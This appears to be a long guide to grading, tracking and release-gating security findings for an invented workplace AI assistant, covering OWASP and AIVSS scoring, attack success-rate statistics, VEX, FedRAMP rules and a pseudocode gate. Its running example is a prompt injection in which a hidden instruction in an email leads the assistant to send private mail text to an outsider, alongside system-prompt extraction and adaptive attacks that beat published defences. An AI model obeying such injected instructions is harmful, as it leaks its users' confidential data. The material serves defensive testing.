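| F5, made-up leave figure | High | An ordinary question is enough to cause it, and employees may make decisions about their leave on a false figure. |
| F6, library with a published flaw | Critical | The published CVSS score is 9.8, which is in the critical band. |

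F3 has a low severity even though system prompts are easy to extract. A high likelihood would have made it medium, but only employees can question the assistant, and they have little motive. With a score of 1 for motive and 4 for a group limited to the company's own network, the average likelihood is 5.5, which is medium. Combined with low impact, that gives a low severity. F3 would have no grade under Microsoft's table and would be informational on SecureFlag's scale. All three results reflect the same view of the leak, though a reader who saw only the labels might think the reviewers disagreed.

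F1's grade does not depend on F2. The estimate of 150 affected employees assumes that each successful attack takes text only from the inbox of the person who asked for the summary. If the developers restrict the mail account, F1 will still be critical until they fix the attack itself.

The reason for grading F6 critical is much weaker, since under the company's rule its published score is enough. The reviewers have not shown that an outsider can reach the faulty code through the assistant. If they had graded F6 with the OWASP matrix, they would have had to investigate that before estimating its likelihood.

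## How do autonomy and randomness change the grade?

The reviewers graded F1, the hidden instruction in an email, with a method that OWASP wrote for ordinary software. Such methods handle an AI assistant's autonomy and randomness poorly. The same flaw does more damage when the assistant can act, and the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

CVSS only partly covers the first difficulty. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the add-on skills that extend an agent's abilities, notes that CVSS 4.0 is based only on static characteristics, so a score doesn't reflect how easily an instruction can hijack an agent or how much more dangerous one skill becomes when combined with another. For example, a skill that reads files may be harmless until the agent also has one that sends data out.

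OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to fill this gap. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. In mid-2026, the software security company Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version and called AIVSS early-stage. Reviewers should check for a later version before scoring, because the formula has changed in the past.

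### How AIVSS builds a score

AIVSS starts with the CVSS base score and adds to it based on what the agent can do. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection flaw with a base score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The base score has to come from CVSS 4.0. A company can't start from Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak, for example, because that score uses version 3.1. When scorers rate the harm to other systems, OWASP tells them to include every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools or its messages to other agents.

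The scorer then rates ten amplification factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column gives the invented reviewers' ratings for F1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | F1 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 1 |
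| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for search and questions | Natural language drives tools and planning | 1 |
| Context | No outside signals | Narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules or a fixed seed | Variation within strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Full trace of decisions | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
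| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or run code it wrote | 0 |

Two equations turn these ratings into a score:

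- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

OWASP calls the uplift the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS). The first bracket is the gap between the base score and 10, and the factor total determines how much of that gap the uplift adds to the base score.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97 because many attacks on agents are written in plain language that anyone can reuse.

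The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The scorer rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity using the CVSS bands, so 9.0 or more is critical and 7.0 to 8.9 is high.

### The score for F1

For the base score, the reviewers record that the attack works over a network, is not complex, and needs no special conditions or privileges. They rate user interaction as passive because the victim only asks for a summary. They rate the loss of confidentiality as high for both the assistant, whose context leaks, and the company's mail service, which holds the messages. They find no other harm, so the base score is 8.3.

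Most of the factor ratings follow from the assistant's design. It sends mail without asking anyone, its mail account is not limited to one user, and text in an email can trigger a tool. Opacity gets 0.5 because the log records each call to the mail tool but not why the model made it. Identity gets 0 because the assistant always uses the same account, regardless of what that account can access. The factors total 5.5. The reviewers have a working attack, and no control is in place.

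1. Room above the base score: 10 − 8.3 = 1.7
2. Uplift: 1.7 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.91
3. AIVSS: (8.3 + 0.91) × 1 = 9.21, which rounds to 9.2

F1 is therefore critical, as it was under the OWASP matrix. The base score alone would have made it high.

The result depends on where the scorer draws the system's boundary. If the reviewers treated the mailbox as part of the assistant, they would count no separate harm to the mail service. The base score would then be 7.1 and the AIVSS score 8.6, which is high. Microsoft and the NVD disagreed over a similar boundary in EchoLeak. OWASP tells scorers to count every system the agent can reach, which favours the higher score.

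Reducing the uplift has a limited effect on the score. If a person had to approve every action, autonomy would fall to 0, but the score would still be 9.0. Removing the tool's ability to send mail outside the company would lower the score more, because it would reduce the harm measured by the base score.

When a flaw has a low base score, the uplift can make up most of the total. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant so that it gives inaccurate results. The base score is 2.1, and an uplift of 5.0 brings the total to 7.1. For such findings, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory because patching the technical flaw would make little difference.

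### What the factors describe

Under the rating scale, a factor's score depends on whether the agent has a characteristic, but in the worked examples it often depends on whether that characteristic matters to the attack. In an example about a compromised software library, OWASP rates language as 0 because the attack is in code, even though the victim is an agent.

In F1, the invented assistant keeps notes between sessions, but the attack doesn't use them, so the reviewers rated persistence 0. If they had rated the assistant instead of the attack, persistence would be 1, the factor total 6.5 and the score 9.4, though F1 is critical either way.

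F3, the recited system prompt, is more sensitive to this choice. If a scorer counts the leak as a low loss of confidentiality, the base score is 5.3. Adding the assistant's full factor total of 6.5 raises F3's score to 8.3 (high), even though the prompt covers only tone and date formats. If the scorer counts only the factors that help someone extract the prompt, the total might be 1.5 and the score 6.0 (medium).

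Rating the attack makes more sense, because otherwise every minor flaw in a capable agent gets a large uplift. Even then, F3 scores higher than the low grade the reviewers gave it. The company should write down which interpretation it uses, or two careful scorers could get different grades from the same scale.

### Credit for controls

The mitigation factor can lower a grade before anyone has shown that a control works. OWASP's description of partial mitigation includes controls that nobody has validated under realistic attack. If the developers of the invented assistant added a confirmation step and a scorer rated it as partial mitigation, F1 would fall from 9.2 (critical) to 7.6 (high) without any new tests.

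A finding with a partial mitigation cannot be critical, because its score cannot exceed 10 × 0.83 = 8.3. The mitigated score can also fall below the CVSS base score, as it does here, although OWASP describes the base as a "risk floor".

Elsewhere, OWASP tells scorers to leave the factor at 1 unless they can demonstrate effective, validated controls. The invented company should follow that instruction because it is safer than the description of partial mitigation. The company should also record the score without the mitigation factor, so readers can see how much of the grade depends on a control.

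OWASP chose the values by judgment. It set the lowest factor at 0.67 because it believes no control can remove all the risk an agent adds. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their controls work.

### Arithmetic on an ordinal scale

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but the gaps between them aren't equal. The step from 5 to 6 therefore doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

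It therefore advises reviewers not to average the scores of several findings, because the result has no clear meaning. It also advises them to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a finding scored 9.7 doesn't need fixing before one scored 9.4.

The warning also applies to the formula's inputs, but OWASP doesn't follow it there. The formula adds up ten ratings as if two partial characteristics always equalled one full one, and as if autonomy and memory always mattered equally. It then multiplies the total by the gap between the CVSS score and 10, even though a one-point difference in CVSS doesn't always mean the same difference in harm. The result may still be useful as a rule for sorting findings, but reporting it with decimals implies more precision than the ratings can support.

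A small change in one rating can still move a finding from one severity band to another. OWASP's example of an employee who poisons an agent's document database scores 8.9, just below critical, with non-determinism rated 0.5. A rating of 1 would have raised the score to 9.1, into the critical band. Reviewers should recheck any score within a few tenths of a boundary and record which rating decided the band.

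OWASP's project team is also working on decision trees, in which a reviewer answers a series of questions to arrive at an action. These would avoid the arithmetic, but the reviewer would still need judgment to answer the questions. The team intends the trees to complement the scores.

### Whether the scores have been validated

Two kinds of evidence on AIVSS exist so far, and neither shows that a higher score predicts more harm. The first is a December 2025 survey of project contributors, which OWASP describes as a validation signal. The respondents ranked ten types of agentic risk by severity and put access control failures first. Since they were contributors, the survey mostly shows what the people behind AIVSS already thought.

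In the survey, goal manipulation ranked among the three most severe risks, but its worked example has the lowest score of the ten. This difference doesn't support the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula is wrong either, because each example covers one scenario and the survey covered whole categories.

The second kind of evidence is how often scorers agree. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. Eight participants from universities and industry answered the CVSS and factor questions for threats from a set of 25, and the researchers calculated severity bands from the answers. Two raters' answers put a threat in the same band about 92% of the time.

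That is much better agreement than Wunder and colleagues found for CVSS, but the conditions were favourable. Aviv and colleagues gave everyone two practice examples and extra rules for the most ambiguous factors, and specified the system's architecture for each threat. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

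The study also used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averaged the CVSS base score and the factor total. Aviv and colleagues gave a base score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5 to a threat in which hostile text influences a payment before the user authorises it. The old formula gave 7.2 (high), while version 0.8 gives 9.4 (critical) from the same two numbers. A severity recorded as "AIVSS: critical" is therefore incomplete without the version.

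Even perfect agreement would show only that scorers apply the method consistently. To test the scores' accuracy, someone would have to track scored findings over time and check whether higher scores preceded more frequent or more serious incidents. Until then, the invented company has reason to use AIVSS as a second check on F1 and keep the OWASP matrix for its official grade.

### An attack that works some of the time

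AIVSS has a factor for non-determinism but nowhere to enter a success rate, so F1 scores 9.2 whether the attack works in 30% of attempts or 4%. If the model obeyed the hidden instruction every time, a scorer could rate non-determinism as 0, which would lower the score to 9.0 even though the attack would be more reliable.

Results vary because the software usually picks each token partly at random from those to which the model assigns a high probability, so the same email can produce a harmless summary one morning and a leak the next. A single test shows very little, so testers repeat the attack and calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

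The first test of F1 had 6 successes in 20 attempts, or 30%. Suppose the developers then put markers around the text of incoming mail to help the model treat it as data. The testers write ten attack emails, try each one 30 times on the second release candidate, and record 12 successes in 300 attempts, or 4%.

A different run of 300 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. The whole interval is above the manager's limit of 1%, so the test gives good evidence that the new version still fails. The interval for the first test was much wider, about 15% to 52%, because that test had only 20 attempts.

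The markers seem to have helped, since the two intervals don't overlap. But the comparison is fair only if the new emails are as good as the original one.

### What a small test can miss

A 4% success rate per attempt understates the risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker can easily send 50 emails, and at 4% per attempt the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

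A short test can miss the problem, because the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. If the testers had repeated their original 20-attempt test on the second release candidate, they could easily have seen no successes and concluded that the developers had fixed F1.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 4% | Highest rate still plausible after no successes |
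|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 14% |
| 50 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 | 2% | 3% |
| 300 | Less than 0.001% | 1% |

The last column gives the upper 95% bound, which is the success rate at which a run would have no successes only 5% of the time. For tests of this size or larger, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 300 attempts without a success, it is about 1%.

The testers therefore need about 300 attempts without a single success to show that the assistant meets the manager's limit of 1 in 100. A test planned to allow one success would need about 473 attempts to reach the same bound. They should choose the number before they start, because a tester who keeps going until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck. Software can run most of these attempts automatically, so the test mainly requires computing time and people to check which attempts really leaked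 something.

These calculations assume the attempts are independent, which may not be true. Perhaps the attack always works on the 4% of employees whose inboxes contain a certain kind of message and never works on the rest. Sending 50 emails to one employee would be no better than sending one, while sending one email to each of 50 employees would still succeed at least once about 87% of the time. The testers should therefore use several different mailboxes and report the results for each.

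### Attackers who adapt

An average over fixed test emails also understates what a capable attacker can do. Suppose all 12 successes came from one of the ten emails, which was tried 30 times. The average across all ten is still 4%, but an attacker who found that email would stop sending the others and succeed about 40% of the time.

Attackers can find it because F1 gives them feedback. When an attack succeeds, private text arrives at their address, so they know which wording worked and can write variations on it. A fixed set of test emails doesn't change in response to failure, and it becomes less informative if the developers adjust the assistant until those particular emails stop working.

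Published defences have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that got past twelve of them, although attack success rates against most of the twelve were near zero in their original evaluations.

A rate measured with fixed emails is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the rate after release. The invented company could give a tester who didn't build the defence a week to break it, and let them revise the emails after each failure. The result would depend on the tester's skill, so the report should describe who attacked, for how long and with what knowledge of the system. It should give the rate for the most successful email alongside the average.

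### What to record with the grade

F1 should stay critical despite the drop from 30% to 4%. The reviewers based its business impact on an estimate of 150 affected employees. One email to each of the 500 employees would now affect only about 20, but nine emails to each would bring the total back to about 150 if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed. Nobody reviews the mail tool's log, so the attempts could realistically go unnoticed.

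A low success rate justifies a lower grade better when attempts are hard to repeat. If the company's software locked out a sender after one suspicious email, and attackers couldn't easily switch to another address, an attacker's overall chance of success would be close to 4%. The reviewers would have to test the lockout before relying on it.

Findings without an attacker need a different calculation. For F5, the made-up leave figure, nobody is searching for the question most likely to produce a false answer, so the average error rate matters more. If the assistant gave a false figure in 2% of answers and employees asked 3,000 questions about leave each year, about 60 answers would be wrong. The reviewers should use test questions that resemble the ones employees ask.

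The success rate says nothing about the damage, so the record also needs the worst effect that an attack could reach. This can be much worse than anything the testers saw. All 12 leaks in the test might have contained lunch invitations, but the same attack could send out a contract. While F2 remains unfixed, the mail account can also reach every mailbox in the company. The reviewers could write:

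> Finding F1 is rated critical in the second release candidate. Using ten fixed emails they had written, the testers succeeded in 12 of 300 attack attempts (4%, 95% interval 2.3% to 6.9%). At worst, the attack can send an outsider confidential text from any mailbox in the company.

Readers need the number of attempts to tell a result of zero in 20 from zero in 300, and the worst effect to tell a 4% chance of a rhyming answer from a 4% chance of a stolen contract. They also need the version, because a new model or tool can change both the rate and the effect. OWASP likewise advises reassessment after such changes.

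## What does a finding's status mean, and who may change it?

The reviewers of the invented assistant have graded six findings. Each finding's status shows whether anyone has repaired it, which the grade doesn't show. For example, F1, the hidden instruction in an email, is critical both before and after an engineer works on it.

Some teams use very few statuses. Aona's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Security Checklist*, a template from a company that monitors workplace AI use, has three: open, in progress and closed. These are adequate for tracking tasks but too vague for a release decision. A finding marked "in progress" may already have a complete but untested fix, and one marked "closed" may have passed a retest or may only have had its risk accepted by a manager.

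### The permitted moves

The invented company uses five statuses in sequence: reported, confirmed, in repair, fixed and awaiting retest, and closed. A finding can also leave the sequence if it is marked false positive, duplicate, not affected or risk accepted. The company defined these names and rules itself because neither the OWASP list nor the AI RMF prescribes a set of statuses.

| Move | Evidence needed | Who may approve it |
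|---|---|---|
| New → reported | The input, the version and the result | Anyone |
| Reported → confirmed | A second person gets the same result or checks the setting | A security reviewer |
| Confirmed → in repair | An owner, a planned fix and a date | The finding's owner |
| In repair → fixed and awaiting retest | The change and the version that contains it | The finding's owner |
| Awaiting retest → closed | A retest of that version that meets a threshold set beforehand | A tester who did not work on the fix |
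| Awaiting retest → in repair | A retest that misses the threshold | The same tester |
| Reported → false positive | Proof that the reported weakness does not exist | A security reviewer |
| Reported → duplicate | The earlier finding's number, and a reason why one fix would resolve both | A security reviewer |
| Reported or confirmed → not affected | An explanation of why the flaw can't do harm in this product | A security reviewer who did not write the explanation |
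| Confirmed or in repair → risk accepted | A complete acceptance record | The assistant's manager, or the chief operating officer if the risk is outside the company's limits |
| Closed, not affected or risk accepted → confirmed | The attack works again, the explanation no longer holds or the acceptance has expired | A security reviewer |

There is no move from "in repair" straight to "closed", so every repair has to go through a retest.

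Confirming a finding takes more attempts with a language model than with ordinary software. The attack in F1 originally worked in 30% of attempts, so a reviewer who repeated it five times would have had about a 17% chance of seeing it fail every time. Failing to reproduce an attack is therefore weak evidence of a false positive. The logs would provide better evidence. If a tester reports that the assistant revealed a confidential contract, but the logs show that no such contract exists and the model made up the text, the reported leak is a false positive. The invented contract may still deserve its own finding under Misinformation.

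Duplicates need a similar check. Suppose another tester gets private text out by hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation. If the text leaves through the mail tool, the proposed fix for F1 would stop that too, so the reviewer can mark the new report as a duplicate and add the invitation to F1's test cases. If the text leaves through an image address, that fix would not help, and the report needs its own number.

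### Why the person who made the fix should not close the finding

An engineer who repairs a flaw tends to test the attack they had in mind at the time. Someone else is more likely to try a route the engineer overlooked. The engineer may also have promised a date, which makes it tempting to read an ambiguous result as a pass. Tests of an AI assistant produce many ambiguous results. For example, if a summary includes half a sentence from a confidential message, someone has to decide whether that counts as a leak.

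FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, applies a similar principle to its independent assessors. It lets them give a cloud provider general advice, but they can't promise that a particular design will pass. An assessor who had made that promise would later be judging their own recommendation.

A colleague from another team can run the test and decide the finding's status, even if a small team's engineer who fixed the code understands it better than anyone else. The engineer can explain the change and suggest where it might break.

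The rule matters even more for false positives and for findings marked "not affected", because these leave the sequence without a retest. A team under pressure could clear its list faster by arguing that flaws don't matter than by repairing them. FedRAMP lets cloud providers judge whether a flaw is likely to be exploitable, but its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certification.

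### VEX and the library in F6

F6, the library with a published flaw, is the first finding to leave the sequence. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a standard way to state, in a form that software can read, whether a known flaw affects a particular product. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines four statuses:

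- **Under investigation:** the author has not yet reached a conclusion.
- **Affected:** the flaw affects the product, and the statement must include an action, which should describe how to remove or reduce the problem.
- **Fixed:** the product contains a fix.
- **Not affected:** the flaw does not affect the product, and the author must explain why.

The explanation for "not affected" can be free text or one of five standard justifications: the product doesn't contain the flawed component, the component doesn't contain the flawed code, the code never runs, an attacker can't control how it runs, or built-in protections block every known attack.

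F6 fits the justification that the flawed code never runs. The library's flaw is in a function that unpacks compressed archives, and the invented assistant uses the library only to read plain documents. An engineer traces every call from the assistant's code into the library, including indirect calls through other packages, and finds none that reaches the function. A security reviewer repeats the search and approves the status change. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide to the five justifications, gives a similar example in Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never called the flawed code.

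CISA also warns against assuming a single path of execution, since an attacker may be able to divert it. This matters especially for an AI assistant, because the model chooses which tools to call and a hidden instruction can influence the choice. The engineer therefore has to show that no available tool can reach the function, whatever calls the model makes. Observing for a month that the assistant never unpacked an archive would not be enough. If the developers later add a tool that opens attachments or runs code, F6 has to go back to "confirmed" until someone repeats the analysis. The developers should install the corrected library in the next routine update anyway, which would make the analysis unnecessary.

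A VEX statement is an assertion by its author, and CISA says readers may choose not to accept it. The guide also leaves out attacks that combine the flaw with future or unknown flaws. A customer who receives the statement on F6 could reasonably ask for the engineer's analysis.

VEX is less suitable for tracking a repair. It has no status for a fix that awaits a retest, since "fixed" means only that the product contains a fix. It has no status for an accepted risk either, so F3, the recited system prompt, would remain "affected" after the company accepted it. Suppliers also don't have to use all four statuses. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* explains that Docker leaves out "fixed" for its hardened software images.

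### Plans of action and FedRAMP's deadlines

A finding needs a repair date as well as a status. Under NIST's older Risk Management Framework for federal information systems, which is separate from the AI RMF, a senior official decides whether to authorise a system. The official considers, among other documents, a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists known weaknesses, planned repairs, the resources needed and completion dates. A system can therefore start operating with known weaknesses, but the official who authorises it has seen the list and takes responsibility for the risk.

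For F2, the mail account with access to every mailbox, an entry could name the engineer, allow two weeks to restrict the account, and set a milestone after one week for a working version in the test environment. If the engineer misses the milestone, the company learns of the delay a week before the final date.

A plan can also become a way to postpone repairs indefinitely. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says FedRAMP has eliminated POA&Ms for cloud providers and replaced them with a list of accepted weaknesses, because providers mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods. Federal agencies should still keep their own plans where their policies call for them. The change supports a rule for the invented company that a finding nobody intends to repair should have the status "risk accepted", even if the tracker still has a repair date.

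FedRAMP's new rules on vulnerabilities become mandatory on 7 December 2026. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) allowed providers that miss the date to keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027. After that, it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

The deadlines in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) range from 12 hours to 192 days after the provider evaluates a flaw. They depend on the service's certification class, the likely impact on agencies, whether an attacker could probably exploit the flaw, and whether a payload from the internet could trigger it. Suppose the invented company sold its assistant to one federal agency under Class C, the second-highest class. F1 would count as reachable from the internet because anyone can send an email. If it could expose a large amount of the agency's data, its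 impact rating would be N3 on a scale from N0 to N5, and the deadline would be 16 days. With a second agency as a customer, the rating would rise to N4 and the deadline would fall to 4 days.

The provider can meet the deadline by reducing the flaw to a lower impact rating, without eliminating it. The deadlines are recommendations, but at 192 days the provider must classify as accepted any flaw it has not fully mitigated or remediated. It must do so earlier if it already knows it will miss that limit.

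In FedRAMP's scheme, a flaw can become "accepted" because time has passed. The provider must explain the acceptance in its reports, but the required entries don't include an approver or an expiry date. This is fairly reasonable because the agencies receive the reports and decide for themselves whether to keep using the service. The invented company is releasing the assistant to its own employees, who don't have that choice, so it needs to require an approver and an expiry date.

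The same word can also mean different things in different schemes. FedRAMP (2026) defines "false positive" to include flawed code that is present but not in an exploitable state. F6 would probably be a false positive under that definition, while its VEX status would be "not affected". The table gives approximate matches for the company's main statuses.

| Invented company | VEX | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
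| Reported | Under investigation | Detected, before evaluation |
| Confirmed or in repair | Affected | Partially mitigated if the risk has fallen; overdue if the repair is late |
| Fixed and awaiting retest | Fixed, although nobody has verified the fix | No direct match |
| Closed | Fixed | Remediated if the flaw is gone; fully mitigated if the remaining risk is negligible |
| Not affected | Not affected | Usually a false positive |
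| Risk accepted | Affected | Accepted |

### Accepting the risk in F3

Risk acceptance is a decision to release with a known weakness, and the weakness is still there afterwards. For F3, the company's manager writes:

> As manager of the workplace assistant and owner of this risk, I accept the risk in F3 from 1 December 2026 to 1 June 2027. Users can extract the system prompt, which contains only guidance on tone and date formats. An automatic check blocks any release whose system prompt contains a password or an access key. We will review this decision early if anyone adds other confidential material to the prompt, if a security control starts to depend on the prompt's secrecy, or if people outside the company get access to the assistant.

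The real record would include the manager's name. If it named only a team, each member could assume that someone else was watching the risk, and nobody would notice when the person who understood it left. The owner also needs enough authority, and the manager has enough for F3 because F3 is within the company's risk limits.

The reason for a finding's status should be a fact that someone can check later. If the reason is that the system prompt covers only tone and date formats, anyone can open the prompt in six months and see whether that is still true, but a reason like "low risk" would be hard to dispute.

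The automatic check is a compensating control, a measure that limits the harm while the weakness remains. It addresses the most likely way for F3 to become serious, a developer adding a secret to a later version of the prompt, but it won't stop anyone from extracting the prompt. Someone should test the check by trying to release a prompt that contains a fake key.

An expiry date is necessary because people who accept a risk tend to forget about it. On 1 June, F3 returns to "confirmed" unless the manager has reviewed the facts and signed a new acceptance. The six-month period is a judgment, and a more serious risk would justify a shorter one. A review trigger covers changes that happen before the expiry date. If the company opened the assistant to customers in February, far more people could extract the prompt, and the manager should not wait until June to reconsider.

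For cloud services, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) similarly require a report every three months summarising accepted vulnerabilities, to remind agencies of them. Such a report would also let the invented company's managers see whether their accepted risks were accumulating. Misusing acceptance to get a version past a release gate is a separate problem.

### Closing a finding that can't be eliminated

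One repair of F1 has already failed. The markers around incoming mail reduced the attack's success rate only to 4%, above the company's limit of 1%, so F1 went back to "in repair". The third release candidate asks the user to confirm every message to an outside address, and F1 is now fixed and awaiting retest.

FedRAMP distinguishes a remediated flaw, which no longer exists, from a fully mitigated one, which still exists but poses negligible risk. A confirmation step can at best fully mitigate F1, because the model may still follow the hidden instruction and prepare a message. "Closed" will therefore mean that the third release candidate met a threshold for F1, which the record should include.

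The company has to set it before the retest. If testers saw one leak in 300 attempts and had no written threshold, the developers could argue that the email was unrealistic or that one leak was close enough to none. The tester writes this criterion in advance:

> F1 may close if none of 300 attempts on the third release candidate gets private text to an outside address. Testers who did not build the fix choose the emails and also try routes that bypass the mail tool. An employee who does not know about the test responds to every confirmation prompt.

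The last sentence prevents a misleading result. If a test program refused every confirmation, the retest would show only that refusing blocks the message. Suppose the hidden instruction still produces an outgoing message in 4% of attempts, and employees confirm a quarter of those messages without reading them. Private text would then leave in 0.04 × 0.25 = 1% of attempts, which equals the company's limit. The human part of the test requires fairly little work, because at 4% only about 12 of the 300 attempts would need an employee's decision.

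Testers often use a second language model to read the results and flag leaks. This can save time, but the second model can be wrong. FedRAMP does not allow generative output to serve as "deterministic telemetry", its term for verifiable data about a system's state. For F1, the tester should use the mail and network logs to determine whether private text left the company, and attach them to the record.

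### When a closed finding comes back

A repair to ordinary software usually lasts until someone changes the code, but a repair to an AI assistant can also stop working when the model changes, because a new model may respond differently to the same email. If the company rents its model, the supplier may replace it without any change to the company's own code.

Closed findings should therefore become regression tests, which check whether an old fault has returned. For F1, these would include the original email, the most successful variations and the attempts to bypass the mail tool. The company should run them whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a tool or the confirmation step. FedRAMP recommends automatic vulnerability detection on new or significantly changed resources. Aona recommends repeating the whole review after any material change and at least once a year.

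The regular tests can use fewer than 300 attempts if a single leak triggers the full retest. A small run may miss attacks that rarely succeed, so the company should still repeat the full test before releasing a version with a new model. The testers also need to add new attacks from time to time.

If a regression test shows that F1 has returned, its status changes from "closed" to "confirmed". It keeps its number and history, so the next engineer can see which repairs have already failed. The reviewers should check its severity again, since the assistant may have gained tools that make the attack more damaging. If the attack returned unnoticed because nobody had run the tests, that lapse needs its own finding. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their detection and response processes as vulnerabilities.

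### The statuses before the release decision

The remaining findings, F2, F4 and F5, each have an owner, a planned fix and a date, so all of them are in repair.

| Finding (invented) | Severity | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hidden instruction in an email | Critical | Fixed and awaiting retest | Testers make 300 attempts on the third release candidate |
| F2, access to every mailbox | High | In repair | Developers restrict the account, then a tester tries to open another employee's mailbox |
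| F3, recited system prompt | Low | Risk accepted until 1 June 2027 | The manager reviews the acceptance at expiry or after a trigger |
| F4, no cap on a runaway task | Medium | In repair | Developers add a $50 limit, then a tester starts a search that has no answer |
| F5, made-up leave figure | High | In repair | Developers send leave questions to the policy page, then a tester asks them in many different wordings |
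| F6, library with a published flaw | Critical | Not affected | An engineer repeats the analysis if a tool or the library changes |

F6 is still graded critical because the published score has not changed. The wording of the company's gate determines whether a critical finding with that status blocks a release.

The fixes for F1 and F2 both change the mail tool, so a retest of F1 now would not cover the version with the restricted account. The testers could wait for a version with both changes, or test F1 now for an early warning and repeat the test once both changes are in.

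## How does a gate on zero open critical findings work?

The invented company may release a version of its assistant only if no finding is both critical and open. F1, the hidden instruction in an email, blocks the release because it is critical and still open, awaiting a retest. F6, the library with a published flaw, is also critical, but its status is "not affected", so it doesn't block the release. Neither does F5, the made-up leave figure, which is open but has a severity of high.

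Passing the gate permits a release but doesn't require one. Someone still has to decide whether the assistant is worth releasing, as NIST describes in MANAGE 1.1.

### What the company settles in writing

The count of open critical findings depends on definitions that people can reinterpret under pressure. If the developers could argue on release day that "fixed and awaiting retest" is not open, they could exclude F1 and reduce the count to zero without any new test. The company therefore settles six things before the review begins.

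| What to settle | The invented company's rule |
|---|---|
| Severity scheme | The OWASP matrix for weaknesses in the assistant; the published CVSS score for third-party software, taking the higher score if two sources differ |
| Statuses that count as open | Reported, confirmed, in repair, fixed and awaiting retest, risk accepted |
| Version | One release candidate, identified by its model, system prompt, tools, account permissions, search settings and libraries |
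| Required tests | A test or documented check for each of the ten OWASP categories, and a retest of every closed critical finding |
| Age limit on evidence | 30 days |
| Exceptions | Only the chief operating officer, in writing, with an expiry date |

Counting "risk accepted" as open is the strictest choice in the table. A critical finding blocks the release even after someone signs an acceptance of the risk, and only the chief operating officer can allow the version to be released.

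NHIMG's *What do organisations get wrong about AI quality gates?* advises companies to identify the version by tying results to a specific model, prompt, retrieval set and tool configuration. The retrieval set is the documents that the search can reach. It is hard to record for an assistant that reads mail, because it changes with every message. The invented company can record which mailboxes and folders the search covers, but not their contents.

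The gate requires tests because an untested assistant has no findings, so it would otherwise pass with a count of zero. For data poisoning, the company accepts a documented check of where the training and retrieval data came from.

An age limit is useful even if the version hasn't changed, because attackers improve their methods and the supplier of a rented model may alter it without changing its name. The thirty-day limit is a judgment, and a company that releases once a year might choose a different one.

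The gate needs exceptions because it can block an improvement. Suppose a released version has two open critical findings and the developers repair one. The new version would still fail the gate, even though it is safer than the one employees already use. The chief operating officer could sensibly release it, but the result should stay on record as a failure with an exception, so that people can later distinguish it from a version that passed.

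Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* calls for exception requests to include the reason, any short-term measures that reduce the risk, a repair plan and an expiry date. The severity of the risk determines which level of management reviews the request. If the exception expires before the repair is done, the team must seek approval again.

### The procedure

A short program can implement the gate. In this pseudocode, HOLD means the company may not release the version without an exception.

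```
run_gate(version, register, rules):

    if any of the six rules is missing:
        return HOLD

    for each required test:
        if it has no result for this version,
        or the result is too old:
            return HOLD

    count = 0
    for each finding in the register:
        if its severity or status is blank:
            return HOLD
        if its severity is critical:
            if its status is open:
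                count = count + 1
            else if the evidence for its status is missing,
            too old, or about another version:
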